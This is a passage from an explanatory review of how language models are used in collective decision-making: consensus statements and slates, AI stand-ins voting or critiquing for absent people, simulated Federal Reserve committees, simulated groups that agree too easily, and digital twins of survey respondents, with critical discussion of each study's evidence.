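| One person | 0 | 2 | 5 |
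| Total | 33 | 25 | 34 |

The process adds one statement at a time. In each round, it looks for the statement whose third-highest rating among the remaining people is as high as possible, assigns it to the three people who rate it highest, and removes them from later rounds.

1. "Answer freely" and "Refer to a doctor" tie, because at least three people give each of them a 6. Suppose the process picks "Answer freely" and assigns it to three of the five.
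2. Among the six who remain, "Refer to a doctor" still has three ratings of 6, while the third-highest rating for "Answer freely" is now 1. The process picks "Refer to a doctor" for the group of three.
3. Two of the five and the single person remain. "Answer, but explain the risks" is best for them, since none of them rates it below 4.

If the group chose one statement by total rating, it would choose "Answer, but explain the risks". A slate that repeated this statement three times would break the guarantee, because three people would each get a statement they rate at 3 when they would give "Refer to a doctor" a 6. One person in nine is too few for the guarantee to apply, and the single person got a good statement here only because two others could accept it.

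Fish and colleagues proved that this process always meets the guarantee if the language model performs both tasks perfectly. The guarantee covers every statement that anyone could write, not only those that participants submitted. In practice, a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. If it can consider only somewhat fewer than n/k people at a time, no process can guarantee representation in every imaginable population. But if opinions have enough structure, random samples are enough, and the required sample size does not depend on how many people take part.

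The researchers tested how well a language model performs these tasks by asking 100 US residents about abortion policy. GPT-4o predicted ratings it had not seen with an average error of 0.93 on a seven-point scale. When two people rated the same statement differently, it correctly predicted who rated it higher 83 percent of the time. It was worse at finding people who could agree on a statement, so the researchers used a clustering algorithm for that and used the language model only for writing.

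The process condensed the 100 people's views into five statements. The researchers then surveyed another 100 US residents and assigned an equal number to each statement. Of these, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. This is strong evidence that five statements can cover most of the opinions in such a sample. It doesn't show that people would accept the other four statements, and the slate doesn't settle what the law should be.

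Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, added a limit on the total number of words, so that a slate can contain a few long statements or many short ones. They also proved that a weaker guarantee holds when the language model makes mistakes. As the errors grow, a group must be larger and prefer another statement more strongly before it has a valid complaint. In tests on drug reviews and on a Polis discussion about improving a city, their system beat four simpler methods on satisfaction and proportionality.

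They also explain why the guarantee includes equal shares. Suppose nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite view. A slate with two statements of equal length, one for each view, gives everyone something to agree with, but it makes the group look evenly divided. The balanced guarantee gives the majority view nine tenths of the words.

### What critics object to

A text that everyone can sign may say very little. A related philosophical objection is that an AI mediator should not aim at consensus at all. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas did not want deliberation steered toward consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to work out their own views together. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement as a fair record of a discussion without sharing every view in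 it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that common ground can include a statement that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which gives the group an agenda for its next discussion. The Habermas Machine could produce such statements, but it is trained to write drafts that people endorse, and they will not always prefer the draft that describes their disagreement clearly.

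A slate avoids much of this problem because its statements can contradict each other. Fish and colleagues had each statement express a whole viewpoint. They found that if people could count partial agreement with several statements, the slate would fill up with vague and inoffensive ones. A constitution has more trouble, because a chatbot has to act on it. Suppose a user asks what dose of a painkiller is dangerous. Nearly everyone may agree that a chatbot should be helpful and avoid harm, but those votes do not settle what it should answer. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model and write that people will need much more say in them. OpenAI asked participants about concrete answers, which exposes the conflicts, but they too did not have to weigh one principle against another.

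Critics also worry about who frames the options. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Palomo Hernández's argument that the optimisation target, the training data and the aggregation method all build in a view of what deliberation is for. A language model that drafts every statement can also leave out an argument or choose loaded words, and participants can only rank what it offers. Tessler and colleagues tested whether groups in the online assembly moved toward the side their statements favoured. They were not significantly more likely to do so, although the estimated effect was positive. The test measures only whether a text leans toward yes or no, so it would miss an omitted option. The critiques are a better safeguard, since a participant who notices an omission can ask for what is missing.

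Human editors have similar power. Huang and colleagues wrote the first statements, removed most of the submissions and reworded the rest, and OpenAI selected every prompt. Several people at a time merged statements for the public constitution and settled their differences by consensus. Both teams published their data, so outsiders can test whether different choices would have changed the result.

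Another objection is that people lose human contact when they only write to a machine. *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post from Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues concede that private exchanges with a mediator leave out body language and the chance to build relationships. But the private format also keeps anyone from dominating the discussion, and the system writes a statement in seconds. People still need time to write opinions and read drafts, so *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on their behalf.

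None of these procedures obliges anyone to act on the result. OpenAI reviewed its proposals internally, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It also says that public input is less likely to change rules that have more authority within the Model Spec. OpenAI argues that participants judged individual answers and could not see wider risks, such as mass political manipulation. That is a good reason not to adopt every popular proposal automatically, but it does not explain why the company alone should decide which risks outweigh the public's wishes. Scoring formulas cannot answer that question because it is about legitimacy.

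## AI stand-ins for absent committee members

The Habermas Machine can predict how people would rank its drafts, but people still write the critiques. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025, first presented at a workshop in 2023) trained language models to write those critiques on people's behalf. Each model acted as a stand-in, an AI that speaks or votes in place of a particular absent person.

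Developers may want a stand-in to resemble a member by saying what that person would have said, a set of stand-ins to predict what a committee will decide, or a stand-in's vote to count as the member's own. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others. For example, someone who always guesses that a central bank will repeat its last decision is often right, but does not resemble any of the bank's policymakers and has no right to vote in their place.

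### Judging a stand-in by its effect on the group

Jarrett and colleagues consider it too strict to test resemblance by whether the stand-in would say the same things as the person, with the same probabilities, in every situation, because differences in spelling or style may not affect what the group decides. They also think that comparing single remarks can miss how small differences may grow over several rounds of discussion.

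They judge a stand-in by the group's outcome instead. Imagine running a decision procedure many times with the real members, and many times with stand-ins for some or all of them. The measure is

max L(E[Q(outcome with people)], E[Q(outcome with stand-ins)])

Q is each member's payoff from an outcome, E is the average over many runs, and L measures the gap between the two lists of payoffs. The maximum is over every decision procedure and payoff function under consideration, so a good stand-in has to keep the gap small even in the worst case. Jarrett and colleagues proved that an exact copy of a person always passes, and that other stand-ins can pass if they differ from the person only in ways that don't affect the payoffs.

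The result depends on which procedures the test includes. Suppose four of five members would vote yes, but the stand-in for one of the four votes no. Under majority rule, the motion still passes 3 to 2, so the stand-in does no harm. If the motion needs four votes, that no vote defeats it. The test also doesn't penalize a stand-in for misstating someone's view if everyone ends up equally satisfied.

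### Stand-ins that write critiques

In Jarrett and colleagues' experiment, people had already written their own opinions, and the stand-ins wrote only the critiques of the first group statement. The experiment used 1,662 recorded discussions among 2,290 people in the UK, in groups of three to five. The researchers kept 330 of these discussions for testing, with people and questions that were not in the training data. They compared models with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, each with and without fine-tuning on other people's critiques.

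One participant accepted a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The large fine-tuned model's response agreed with the draft and included the same warning. The small fine-tuned model's response only praised the draft, and the response from the large model without fine-tuning questioned whether there should be a wealth tax at all.

The researchers then had the mediator revise the group statement using the stand-ins' critiques, and compared the result with the statement based on the real critiques. A separate model predicted how much the replaced members would agree with each version. Predicted agreement fell significantly when the stand-ins were not fine-tuned, but little or not at all when they were.

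Another language model, PaLM 2, also compared the two versions given the real critiques. When stand-ins replaced one critique per group, all four models did about equally well. Even the small model without fine-tuning had a win rate only 13 percentage points below the ceiling. When stand-ins replaced every critique, the small model's gap grew to 30 points, and the large fine-tuned model did notably better than the others.

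Replacing one member probably had so little effect because the mediator tends to disregard critiques that differ from the rest. If a procedure ignores a dissenting member, that member's stand-in passes the test no matter what it writes.

Stand-ins did best when their prompts included the person's opinions and critiques on other questions. Adding demographics to these made almost no difference, and demographics alone worked much worse, which fits what Orlikowski and colleagues found for annotators.

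These results are based on models' predictions of what people would endorse. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that endorsement by actual people is the most solid measure, but they did not collect it. They also tested only one mediator, although their definition allows for a range of procedures.

### Three simulated policymakers

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets the main US interest rate, is convenient to simulate because it meets eight times a year and announces its decisions. It has 19 members, 12 of whom vote at any one time. Its hawks favour higher rates to control inflation, while its doves favour lower rates to support employment.

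*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) simulates the committee with GPT-4o in five roles. An analyst reads market forecasts, an economist proposes three options, and three members study the data, discuss the options and vote. These members represent types of policymaker rather than actual individuals. The researchers identified the types by clustering past members on nine characteristics, including hawkishness, political party and years of service, and named them Regional Pragmatists, Academic Balancers and Central Policymakers.

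Hou and colleagues tested three versions on the 16 scheduled meetings from February 2023 to December 2024. The best version, which limited each step of the agents' reasoning to 30 words, predicted 15 of the 16 decisions exactly. It got the direction right every time and was wrong only about the size of one change. The basic version predicted 14 decisions correctly, as did a version that first practised on earlier meetings and learned from its mistakes.

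The best version's advantage is therefore a single meeting. With a sample this small, a score of 15 out of 16 is compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 70 to nearly 100 percent. Always predicting no change would have been right nine times. The simulation beat a linear regression by a wide margin, but the regression was a weak baseline, since it got the direction right only five times.

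The inputs also included FedWatch probabilities, which show how likely traders in interest-rate futures consider each outcome. These traders have money at stake and follow the committee closely, so always picking the outcome they considered most likely might have done just as well. Hou and colleagues do not report a score for this method.

GPT-4o may also have memorized some of the decisions from its training data. Hou and colleagues acknowledge this risk and reply that their agents reason from the data for each meeting instead of recalling the outcome. But instructions to reason from the data cannot remove what the model learned in training. The simulation also got all eight of the 2018 meetings right, compared with six for an earlier simulation called MiniFed, but those decisions were several years old when OpenAI released GPT-4o.

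Hou and colleagues credit deliberation for the system's accuracy. To support that claim, they would need to show that five GPT-4o instances in conversation do better than one with the same data and market forecasts, but they report no such test.

### Whether debate improves the forecast

Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa (2025) came closer to making that comparison in *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs for Monetary Policy Decision*, though with a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, and without market forecasts. They gave seven agents economic data and the Beige Book, a report on regional business conditions published two weeks before each meeting. They instructed two agents to be hawks, two to be doves and three to be neutral. The agents debated for up to ten rounds, and if they still disagreed, the option with the most votes won.

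The researchers chose 60 meetings between 2000 and 2025 at which the decision differed from both the one before and the one after. Predicting these decisions is a much harder test than predicting a long run of identical ones. The committee raised rates at 15 of the meetings, cut rates at 15 and made no change at 30.

Takano and colleagues scored the forecasts by F1, averaged over the three outcomes. The full system scored 0.476. It scored 0.415 without debate, and a simple vote of seven agents with neither debate nor assigned beliefs scored 0.399. Differences of this size on 60 meetings could be due to chance. Always predicting no change would score only 0.22, although it would be correct for 30 of the meetings. The full system was correct for 31 and identified 11 of the 30 changes.

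The assigned beliefs had a limited effect. Before any debate, the agent instructed to be a strong dove voted to raise rates 15 times and to cut them 13 times. Debate also made the votes more alike. The share of votes for no change rose from 56 to 70 percent, even though Takano and colleagues conclude that debate reduced the agents' bias toward that option.

### Personas of actual policymakers

Helm and Dassori (2026), in *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, modelled 17 of the committee's 19 actual members. Each persona combines GPT-4o-mini with the member's official biography and a searchable collection of that member's public statements. The collections contain 24,333 passages in total. Individual collections range from 83 passages for the president of the Kansas City bank to 9,855 for the chair, Jerome Powell. When someone asks a persona a question, the system adds the most relevant passages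 to the prompt.

To check whether the personas resembled their members, Helm and Dassori asked every persona the same 30 questions and trained a classifier to identify which persona gave each answer. When the personas had three passages per question, the classifier was right 48 percent of the time on average, compared with 13 percent when they had only a biography and 6 percent by chance. The personas also completed half-finished statements by their members, and the researchers used another classifier to distinguish the results from the originals. It was right about 62 percent of the time, not far above its 58 percent accuracy when comparing two sets of a member's own statements.

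A persona can pass these tests without sharing its member's views, since an answer can be distinctive and wrong. The second test may also be flawed. The passages in the collections are one-sentence summaries that GPT-4o-mini wrote from speeches and transcripts. If the half-finished statements came from these summaries, as the paper's main text suggests, the personas had to imitate GPT-4o-mini's prose as much as their members'.

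Helm and Dassori then used the answers to rank 16 members from most hawkish to most dovish, and compared that ranking with the members' reputations in the news. They measured agreement by Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The personas scored 0.63, so about four in five pairs of members were in the same order in both rankings. But averaging the content of each member's statements, without any persona, also scored 0.63. Helm and Dassori explain that a reputation sums up a whole career, so any average over a career should match it well.

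### What the persona index predicts

Personas might still have an advantage when conditions change. For each meeting, Helm and Dassori began every question with the latest inflation, unemployment and interest rates, and let the personas use only statements that were public before the meeting. They scored each answer from dovish to hawkish and averaged the members' scores to get the index. A simple classifier, fitted to earlier meetings, then made a prediction from the index. The table compares this method with others over the 32 meetings from 2022 to 2025.

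| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Repeat the previous decision | 25 (78%) |
| Index, voting members only | 23 (72%) |
| Index, all modelled members | 22 (69%) |
| Index, chair only | 22 (69%) |
| Same questions without economic data | 19 (59%) |
| Retrieved passages without generated answers | 18 (56%) |
| Personas vote directly | 17 (53%) |
| Taylor rule, a standard formula for setting interest rates | 17 (53%) |
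| Classifier using economic data only | 16 (50%) |
| Always predict no change | 15 (47%) |

The index did better than the economic data or the retrieved passages alone, so the generated answers seem to help. But simply predicting that the committee would repeat its previous decision did better still. That method fails whenever the committee changes course, which it did seven times in this period, and the index got two of those seven right. The index never predicted a cut, so it missed all six cuts.

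The chair's persona alone did as well as all the personas together. Committee members seldom dissent formally, and a forecaster who understands the chair may not need to know much about the others, so the rate decision is a poor test of the other personas' accuracy. Votes in the US Congress reveal more about individuals, and Helm and other colleagues had earlier built a persona of each member to predict those votes.

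When Helm and Dassori asked the personas to vote, as stand-ins on a real committee would have to, the personas did only slightly better than a baseline that always predicts no change. The personas' answers contained useful information about the direction of policy, but the researchers needed a separate classifier to extract it.

Here too, some of the index's accuracy may come from meeting outcomes in GPT-4o-mini's training data, which ends in late 2023. On later meetings, the index was no more accurate than always predicting no change. Helm and Dassori did prevent another kind of leak by not treating the committee's transcripts, which are published five years late, as available on the day of the meeting. Doing so would have raised accuracy from 69 to 75 percent.

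They think the index is more promising as an early signal. It had a correlation of 0.84 with the level of the interest rate eight meetings later, compared with 0.42 for the rate at the time. But the period includes only a few changes in policy direction, and the personas represent the 2026 committee, so the index covers only about half of those who voted in 2018.

Helm works for the company Helivan and Dassori for Wavelength Capital. They run a live version of the index, so they may have a commercial interest in its success. They have published their code and data, so others can check their results. Hou and colleagues, who worked with the bank BNY, could not release their code.

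### Simulated groups that agree too easily

Stand-ins that talk to one another can misrepresent a group even if each starts with the opinion of the member it represents. Shao (2026) tested this in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, using recorded group chats about a logic puzzle. People see four cards, for example A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must decide which cards to turn over to check that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, but many people choose differently.

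Shao replayed 100 group chats with a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in its chat and reasoning modes. One agent stood in for each participant and received the answer that person had given before the discussion. In the main condition, the agent also had instructions to stay in its role and a reminder of that answer at every turn. It did not see the correct answer or the real conversation. The table shows how often everyone in a group ended with the same answer, whether right or wrong.

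| Groups compared | People | Chat mode | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 groups | 24% | 86% | 96% |
| 98 groups, using answers that people actually submitted | 52% | 86% | 96% |
| 45 groups in which every person spoke | 51% | 85% | 96% |

The first row exaggerates the difference. About a fifth of the people never posted anything, while the agents almost always did. The dataset carries forward a silent person's old answers, so one silent member can keep a group from counting as unanimous. The other two comparisons largely remove this problem and still show gaps of about 34 and 44 percentage points. Shao planned only the first comparison and added the other two after seeing the results, but those two use different methods and produce nearly the same result.

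Agreement remained high when Shao made every discussion run to a fixed length instead of stopping at consensus. It was 87 percent in chat mode and 100 percent in reasoning mode, so early stopping alone does not explain why the agents agreed so often. Agreement also did not depend on recognising a famous puzzle. When the cards showed words such as "maple" and "candle" instead of letters and numbers, agreement was still 80 percent in chat mode and 99 percent in reasoning mode. But with these cards, the share of reasoning-mode groups that agreed on a wrong answer rose from 12 to 74 percent, which made consensus a poor sign of accuracy.

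The two modes seem to reach agreement differently. When agents could not see each other's messages, full agreement in chat mode dropped to 31 percent, so conversation accounts for much of the agreement in that mode. In reasoning mode, full agreement was still 91 percent. The agents abandoned the answers they were supposed to defend and solved the original puzzle themselves, and since they all ran on the same model, they mostly reached the same solution.

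Telling agents to stay in their roles reduced agreement in chat mode from 99 to 82 percent, but reminding them of their starting answer at every turn did not reduce it further. These agents knew only one thing about the person they represented. Stand-ins with a longer history, like those of Jarrett and colleagues, might hold their positions better, though Shao did not test this.

AI agents may also behave differently when they discuss opinions than when they solve puzzles. In a small trial, 20 students in five groups discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring, and the agents held on to their opinions more stubbornly than the students did. Five groups are too few for a firm conclusion, but the trial suggests that a correction for simulated discussions can't assume they always produce too much agreement.

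### Permission to speak for someone

When a persona wrongly predicts that a policymaker will vote for no change, the policymaker's actual vote still counts. If the persona cast the vote instead, its mistake would become part of the decision and would be harder to detect, because there would be no real vote to compare it with. People's votes are valid even when they change their minds or vote out of character. A stand-in's vote doesn't have that standing unless the person or the committee's rules gave it that role.

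Public records are enough for a forecast, so Helm and Dassori could build their personas without anyone's permission. The food charity's stakeholders came closer to giving a mandate, because they answered questions to help build models that would vote on their behalf. Jarrett and colleagues intend their stand-ins for simulations that help designers improve a procedure before people use it, not as replacements for people who are accountable for a decision. They warn that the stand-ins copy people's biases and are not trained to be factually accurate or transparent.

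Even people who willingly appoint a stand-in may not tell it enough about what they want. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, analysed this problem as a game between two people. Each person decides how much of their preference to reveal, and their stand-in fills in the rest with its default assumption about what people want. If someone reveals a share α of their preference, the stand-in asks, on average, for α times what the person wants plus (1 − α) times the default. The decision is the average of the two stand-ins' requests. Each person wants the decision to be close to their own preference but also wants to spend little effort explaining themselves.

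Suppose two directors use stand-ins to set a price increase, with a default of 0 percent. Each director's loss is the squared distance between the decision and their preference, plus an effort cost of −ln(1 − α) for revealing a share α of that preference. This is one of the cost functions that Chen and colleagues use. If both directors want 3 percent, each relies partly on the other's effort and reveals only two thirds of their preference. Both stand-ins then submit 2 percent, which becomes the decision, although neither director wants it. If one director wants an increase of 3 percent and the other a cut of 3 percent, they compete, and each reveals eight ninths. The decision is then 0 percent, the same compromise they would have reached by meeting in person.

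Chen and colleagues proved that, in their model, stand-ins never reduce the pair's total loss from the decision itself compared with direct participation, though one of the two people may do better. Stand-ins can still be worthwhile if they save enough effort. For the two directors who agree, they are worthwhile if attending the meeting would add more than about 2.1 units to each one's loss. The model assigns an infinite loss to revealing everything, so nobody does. It also doesn't let the directors see the 2 percent figure and object before it takes effect.

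## Whether finer models of individuals give better group decisions

The two directors who both wanted 3 percent got 2 percent because their stand-ins had only part of the information about what they wanted. Better models of individuals might have prevented this, but a system can predict each member well and still get the group's decision wrong. It can also get the decision right and misrepresent who disagrees with it. Suppose nine people vote 5 to 4 for a proposal. A population model that predicts "yes" for everyone gets the outcome right but misses all four dissenters. Individual models that are right about eight of the nine people are more accurate, but if their one mistake is about a supporter, they predict a 4 to 5 vote and get the outcome wrong.

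Researchers have seldom tested the same system in more than one of these ways. The kidney studies measured results only for individuals, while the full *Jury Learning* model reduced errors by about a third both for single annotators and for the average of ten annotators.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* describes a competition that scores predictions of each person's rating separately from predictions of the group's distribution of ratings. In one item, four annotators rated how closely two questions about aliens matched, on a scale from −5 to 5, and gave −1, −3, 5 and 4. A system that predicts these four ratings but assigns them to the wrong people gets a perfect score for the distribution and a poor one for the individuals.

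### Nine votes predicted one at a time

Suppose a system predicts each of nine members' votes with equal accuracy and independent errors, then announces the majority of the predicted votes. The table shows the chance that this majority matches the real one.

| Real vote | 80% accuracy per member | 90% accuracy per member |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4 | 61% | 71% |
| 6 to 3 | 78% | 91% |
| 7 to 2 | 89% | 98% |
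| 8 to 1 | 95% | 99.5% |

In the 5 to 4 vote, the system gets the outcome right if it misjudges at least as many opponents as supporters. With 90 percent accuracy, it makes no mistakes about the five supporters 59 percent of the time. In another 11 percent of cases, it misjudges one supporter and at least one opponent. Cases where it misjudges two or more supporters and at least as many opponents add less than half a percentage point.

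Halving the error rate therefore helps whatever the margin of the vote, but close votes remain hard to predict. To be right about a 5 to 4 vote 90 percent of the time, the system would need almost 98 percent accuracy per member. People are often less consistent than that in their own answers to contested questions, as the repeated kidney dilemmas showed. Members are also likely to be hardest to predict on the questions that split a committee 5 to 4.

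When a vote has a wide margin, the outcome is easy to predict, but the dissenters are still hard to identify. With 80 percent accuracy in the 8 to 1 vote, the system announces the correct decision 95 percent of the time, but the average predicted tally is 6.6 to 2.4, so the committee looks more divided than it is. On average, 1.6 of the 2.4 predicted opponents, or two thirds, are really supporters. At 90 percent accuracy, almost half of the predicted opponents are still supporters. Reporting who objected, or giving objectors extra influence in the next decision, therefore requires much better individual models than predicting the majority decision does.

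### When the models make the same mistake

These figures depend on the models' errors being independent, as does the Borda count's tolerance of wrong predictions in the food charity's system. If instead all nine predictions are right 90 percent of the time and all nine are wrong otherwise, the chance of getting the outcome right is 90 percent whatever the margin. That is better than 71 percent for the 5 to 4 vote, because an isolated error can no longer change the result. But it is much worse than 99.5 percent for the 8 to 1 vote, because a wide margin doesn't protect against an error that all the models share. Even if only half of the errors are shared, so that all nine models fail together 5 percent of the time, no margin can raise the chance above 95 percent.

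Models of different people may well share errors if they all run on the same language model. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how often language models go wrong on the same cases, using 174,384 votes from 28 models on yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as whether a program works or whether evidence supports a claim. They estimated the correlation between the hidden scores assumed to determine each pair of votes. A correlation of 0 means the errors are independent, and 1 means that two equally accurate voters fail on exactly the same cases.

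Repeated samples from one model had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Taking the majority of three such samples hardly reduced the errors. Models from different families did better, but their errors still had a correlation of about 0.6.

Li and Hai also give a formula for the error rate that a majority vote approaches as the committee grows. If every voter is right with probability p, and every pair has error correlation ρ, this limit is Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, the limit is 14 percent, compared with 20 percent for a single voter. With independent errors it would be zero.

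The study did not ask models to predict how particular people would vote. Stand-ins for nine people receive nine different descriptions, so their errors should be less alike than those in nine answers to the same prompt. But the descriptions cannot remove a gap or tendency that all the stand-ins share because they use the same underlying model, such as the pull toward one answer in Shao's simulated groups. Measuring how correlated the stand-ins' errors are would require comparing those errors across many real votes.

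Letting the models deliberate does not seem to solve the problem. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026), groups of three small language models estimated the number of disks in a jar and judged conference papers, among other tasks. When the three models came from different companies, their consensus was more accurate than the average of their separate answers, but deliberation did not improve accuracy in groups of three copies of the same model. These tasks also had an external standard of correctness, so the results measure accuracy, not how well deliberation represents people who disagree about values.

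### Digital twins of survey respondents

Survey researchers have tested detailed models of individuals on far more people than any committee could include. They use the term "digital twin" for a language model that predicts one real person's answers from extensive information about that person.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) was an influential early test. An AI interviewer questioned 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, and a language model used the transcripts to predict their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. The original version reported that the predictions were 85 percent as accurate as people were at reproducing their own earlier answers. A later revision uses the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and adds measures of the whole sample. The table shows the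 revised results for the survey.

| Measure | Twins given demographics | Twins given interview and survey answers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual answers predicted correctly | 60% | 73% | 80% (same people two weeks later) |
| Average error in a question's mean answer, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average strength of correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

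Here, finer models improved predictions of both individuals and the group. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right 59 percent of the time, so demographics alone added almost nothing to predictions of individuals. The last two rows, which matter most for dissent, show that even the better twins gave too few unusual answers and that their attitudes followed ideology too closely. A simulated committee of these twins would probably have too few members who side with their political camp on most questions but break with it on one.

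The improvement did not extend to games played for real money, such as choosing how much to share with a stranger. The twins with interviews and survey answers missed people's choices by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for twins with only demographics and 0.28 for predicting the sample's average choice for everyone. Park and colleagues also warn that accurate predictions of individuals do not guarantee an accurate representation of the population.

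### A less favourable test

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got much weaker results from 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects including hiring algorithms, privacy and news sharing. Each twin had one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions from the *Twin-2K-500* dataset (2025). When participants in that dataset repeated tasks, they matched their own earlier answers about 82 percent of the time. The researchers measured accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, with distance expressed as a fraction of the scale's length.

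| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Random answers would have scored 0.629 for accuracy, so most of the apparent success came from knowing roughly how anyone would answer. A twin that always gives a typical answer will rarely be far off, so a low average error is not by itself evidence that the twin models the individual. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of personality, reaches the same conclusion about average error.

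The extra information helped rank people, as the rising correlation shows. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen without any gain in accuracy. Suppose two people with the same demographics rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. Twins based on demographics might answer 3 for both, while the detailed twins answer 3 and 5. Both pairs are off by one point per person, but only the detailed twins put the two people in the right order. However, the detailed twins give a worse group average, 4 instead of the real 3, which the demographic twins match.

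Across all outcomes, the twins' average answer differed from people's by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that a sample of about ten people would estimate the average equally well. A committee of nine could more simply ask its members. The twins' answers also varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes.

The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views, so a vote among the twins would represent poorer people and those far from the political centre less faithfully. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, richer information reduced the accuracy gap between education groups from 6.9 to 2.7 percentage points, and between income groups from 3.7 to 2.6.

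The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their different results. Park and colleagues predicted answers about politics, religion and family from interviews that covered many of the same topics. They removed questions that overlapped closely, but the interviews still answered about one in ten of the scored questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about new situations that the earlier answers often did not touch. They used an older language model, GPT-4.1, for their main results, but replacing it with several others, including Gemini 3 Pro, did not improve the results overall. A committee that wants twins to vote on routine questions is in a situation closer to Park and colleagues' study, while one that faces an unfamiliar proposal is closer to Peng and colleagues'.

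### Right about the group, wrong about its members

Digital twins can be accurate about a group without being accurate about any individual in it. Randomly reassigning the twins' answers among the participants would leave the average and spread unchanged, but the answers would no longer provide any information about particular people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) found nearly this pattern in 12 psychological experiments from *Twin-2K-500*.

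In one experiment, changing the wording of a choice shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and their twins' by 0.94. But among people who saw the same wording, the correlation between their answers and their twins' was 0.003. The twins reproduced the group's shift but gave almost no information about how individuals differed. In another experiment, the correlation was 0.26, the highest in any of the experiments, but the twins' answers shifted slightly in the opposite direction from people's. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.03.

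Wang and colleagues then tested whether twins could fill in for missing participants. When a study had recruited 90 percent of the people it needed, the twins' answers could not make up for the missing 10 percent in any of the 12 experiments. An organisation that polls some members and simulates the rest faces the same problem, although its decisions may need less precision than a scientific study does.

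More information about each person did not reliably improve the group estimate either. Wang and colleagues had language models predict how much American Democrats and Republicans overestimate each other's hostility. In real answers, they overestimated it by 24 to 38 points. One model, Qwen3.8, missed these figures by an average of 24 points when given only each person's party, 20 with nine facts, and 29 with a summary of the full profile. GPT-5.4 was most accurate when given the summary. The models made predictions for different people from those who gave the real answers, so some of the error may reflect differences between the two samples.

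If the aim is only to estimate how opinion divides, developers may not need individual models. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system built without interviews or individual training records. On unseen questions from familiar kinds of surveys, about 4.5 percent of its predicted answers would have to change to match the real distribution, compared with 5.6 percent when using the national figure instead. But on new questions, general-purpose Claude models did better than the specialised system.

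Individual predictions can still improve a group estimate by filling gaps in people's answers. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used data from volunteers who compared randomly chosen pairs of 67 policies during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. There are 2,211 possible pairs, more than anyone would want to judge. Language models fine-tuned on the volunteers' choices predicted their other choices better than a rule that assumed everyone supports all the proposals of their own side's candidate. Adding predicted choices to a random sample of the data also gave a closer estimate of all participants' preferences than the sample alone. The test covered only the volunteers, not Brazilian voters as a whole.

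### When people differ in direction as well as emphasis

How much a group loses by using one model for everyone may depend on the way its members differ. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, compared types of difference in ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters, who had judged faces, artworks, photographs and jokes. He represented each item by its position on several shared dimensions, such as how abstract or figurative an artwork is. He then fitted four models, each allowing more individual variation than the one before:

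- Everyone judges in the same way.
- People give the dimensions different weights, but all favour the same end of each one.
- People can also favour opposite ends, or combine the dimensions differently.
- People can also have reactions to particular items that the dimensions do not explain.

The models estimated a new person's preferences from a few judgements, often 20, and predicted that person's remaining judgements. For the attractiveness of faces, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings rose from 0.590 using the average rating to 0.622 using individual weights. Allowing people to favour opposite ends of a dimension gave little or no further improvement in most face datasets. People differed in how much they cared about a dimension, but Higashi found no statistical evidence that some favoured the opposite end.

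For artworks, by contrast, in a dataset with 553 raters, the correlation rose from 0.43 with one model for everyone to 0.55 with individual weights and 0.58 when the model allowed reversals, using 100 ratings per person. Most of the variation between people lay along the line from abstract to figurative art, and 28 percent of raters were on the opposite side from the population as a whole. Preferences varied continuously from one side to the other, with many people near the middle, so these raters did not form a separate group.

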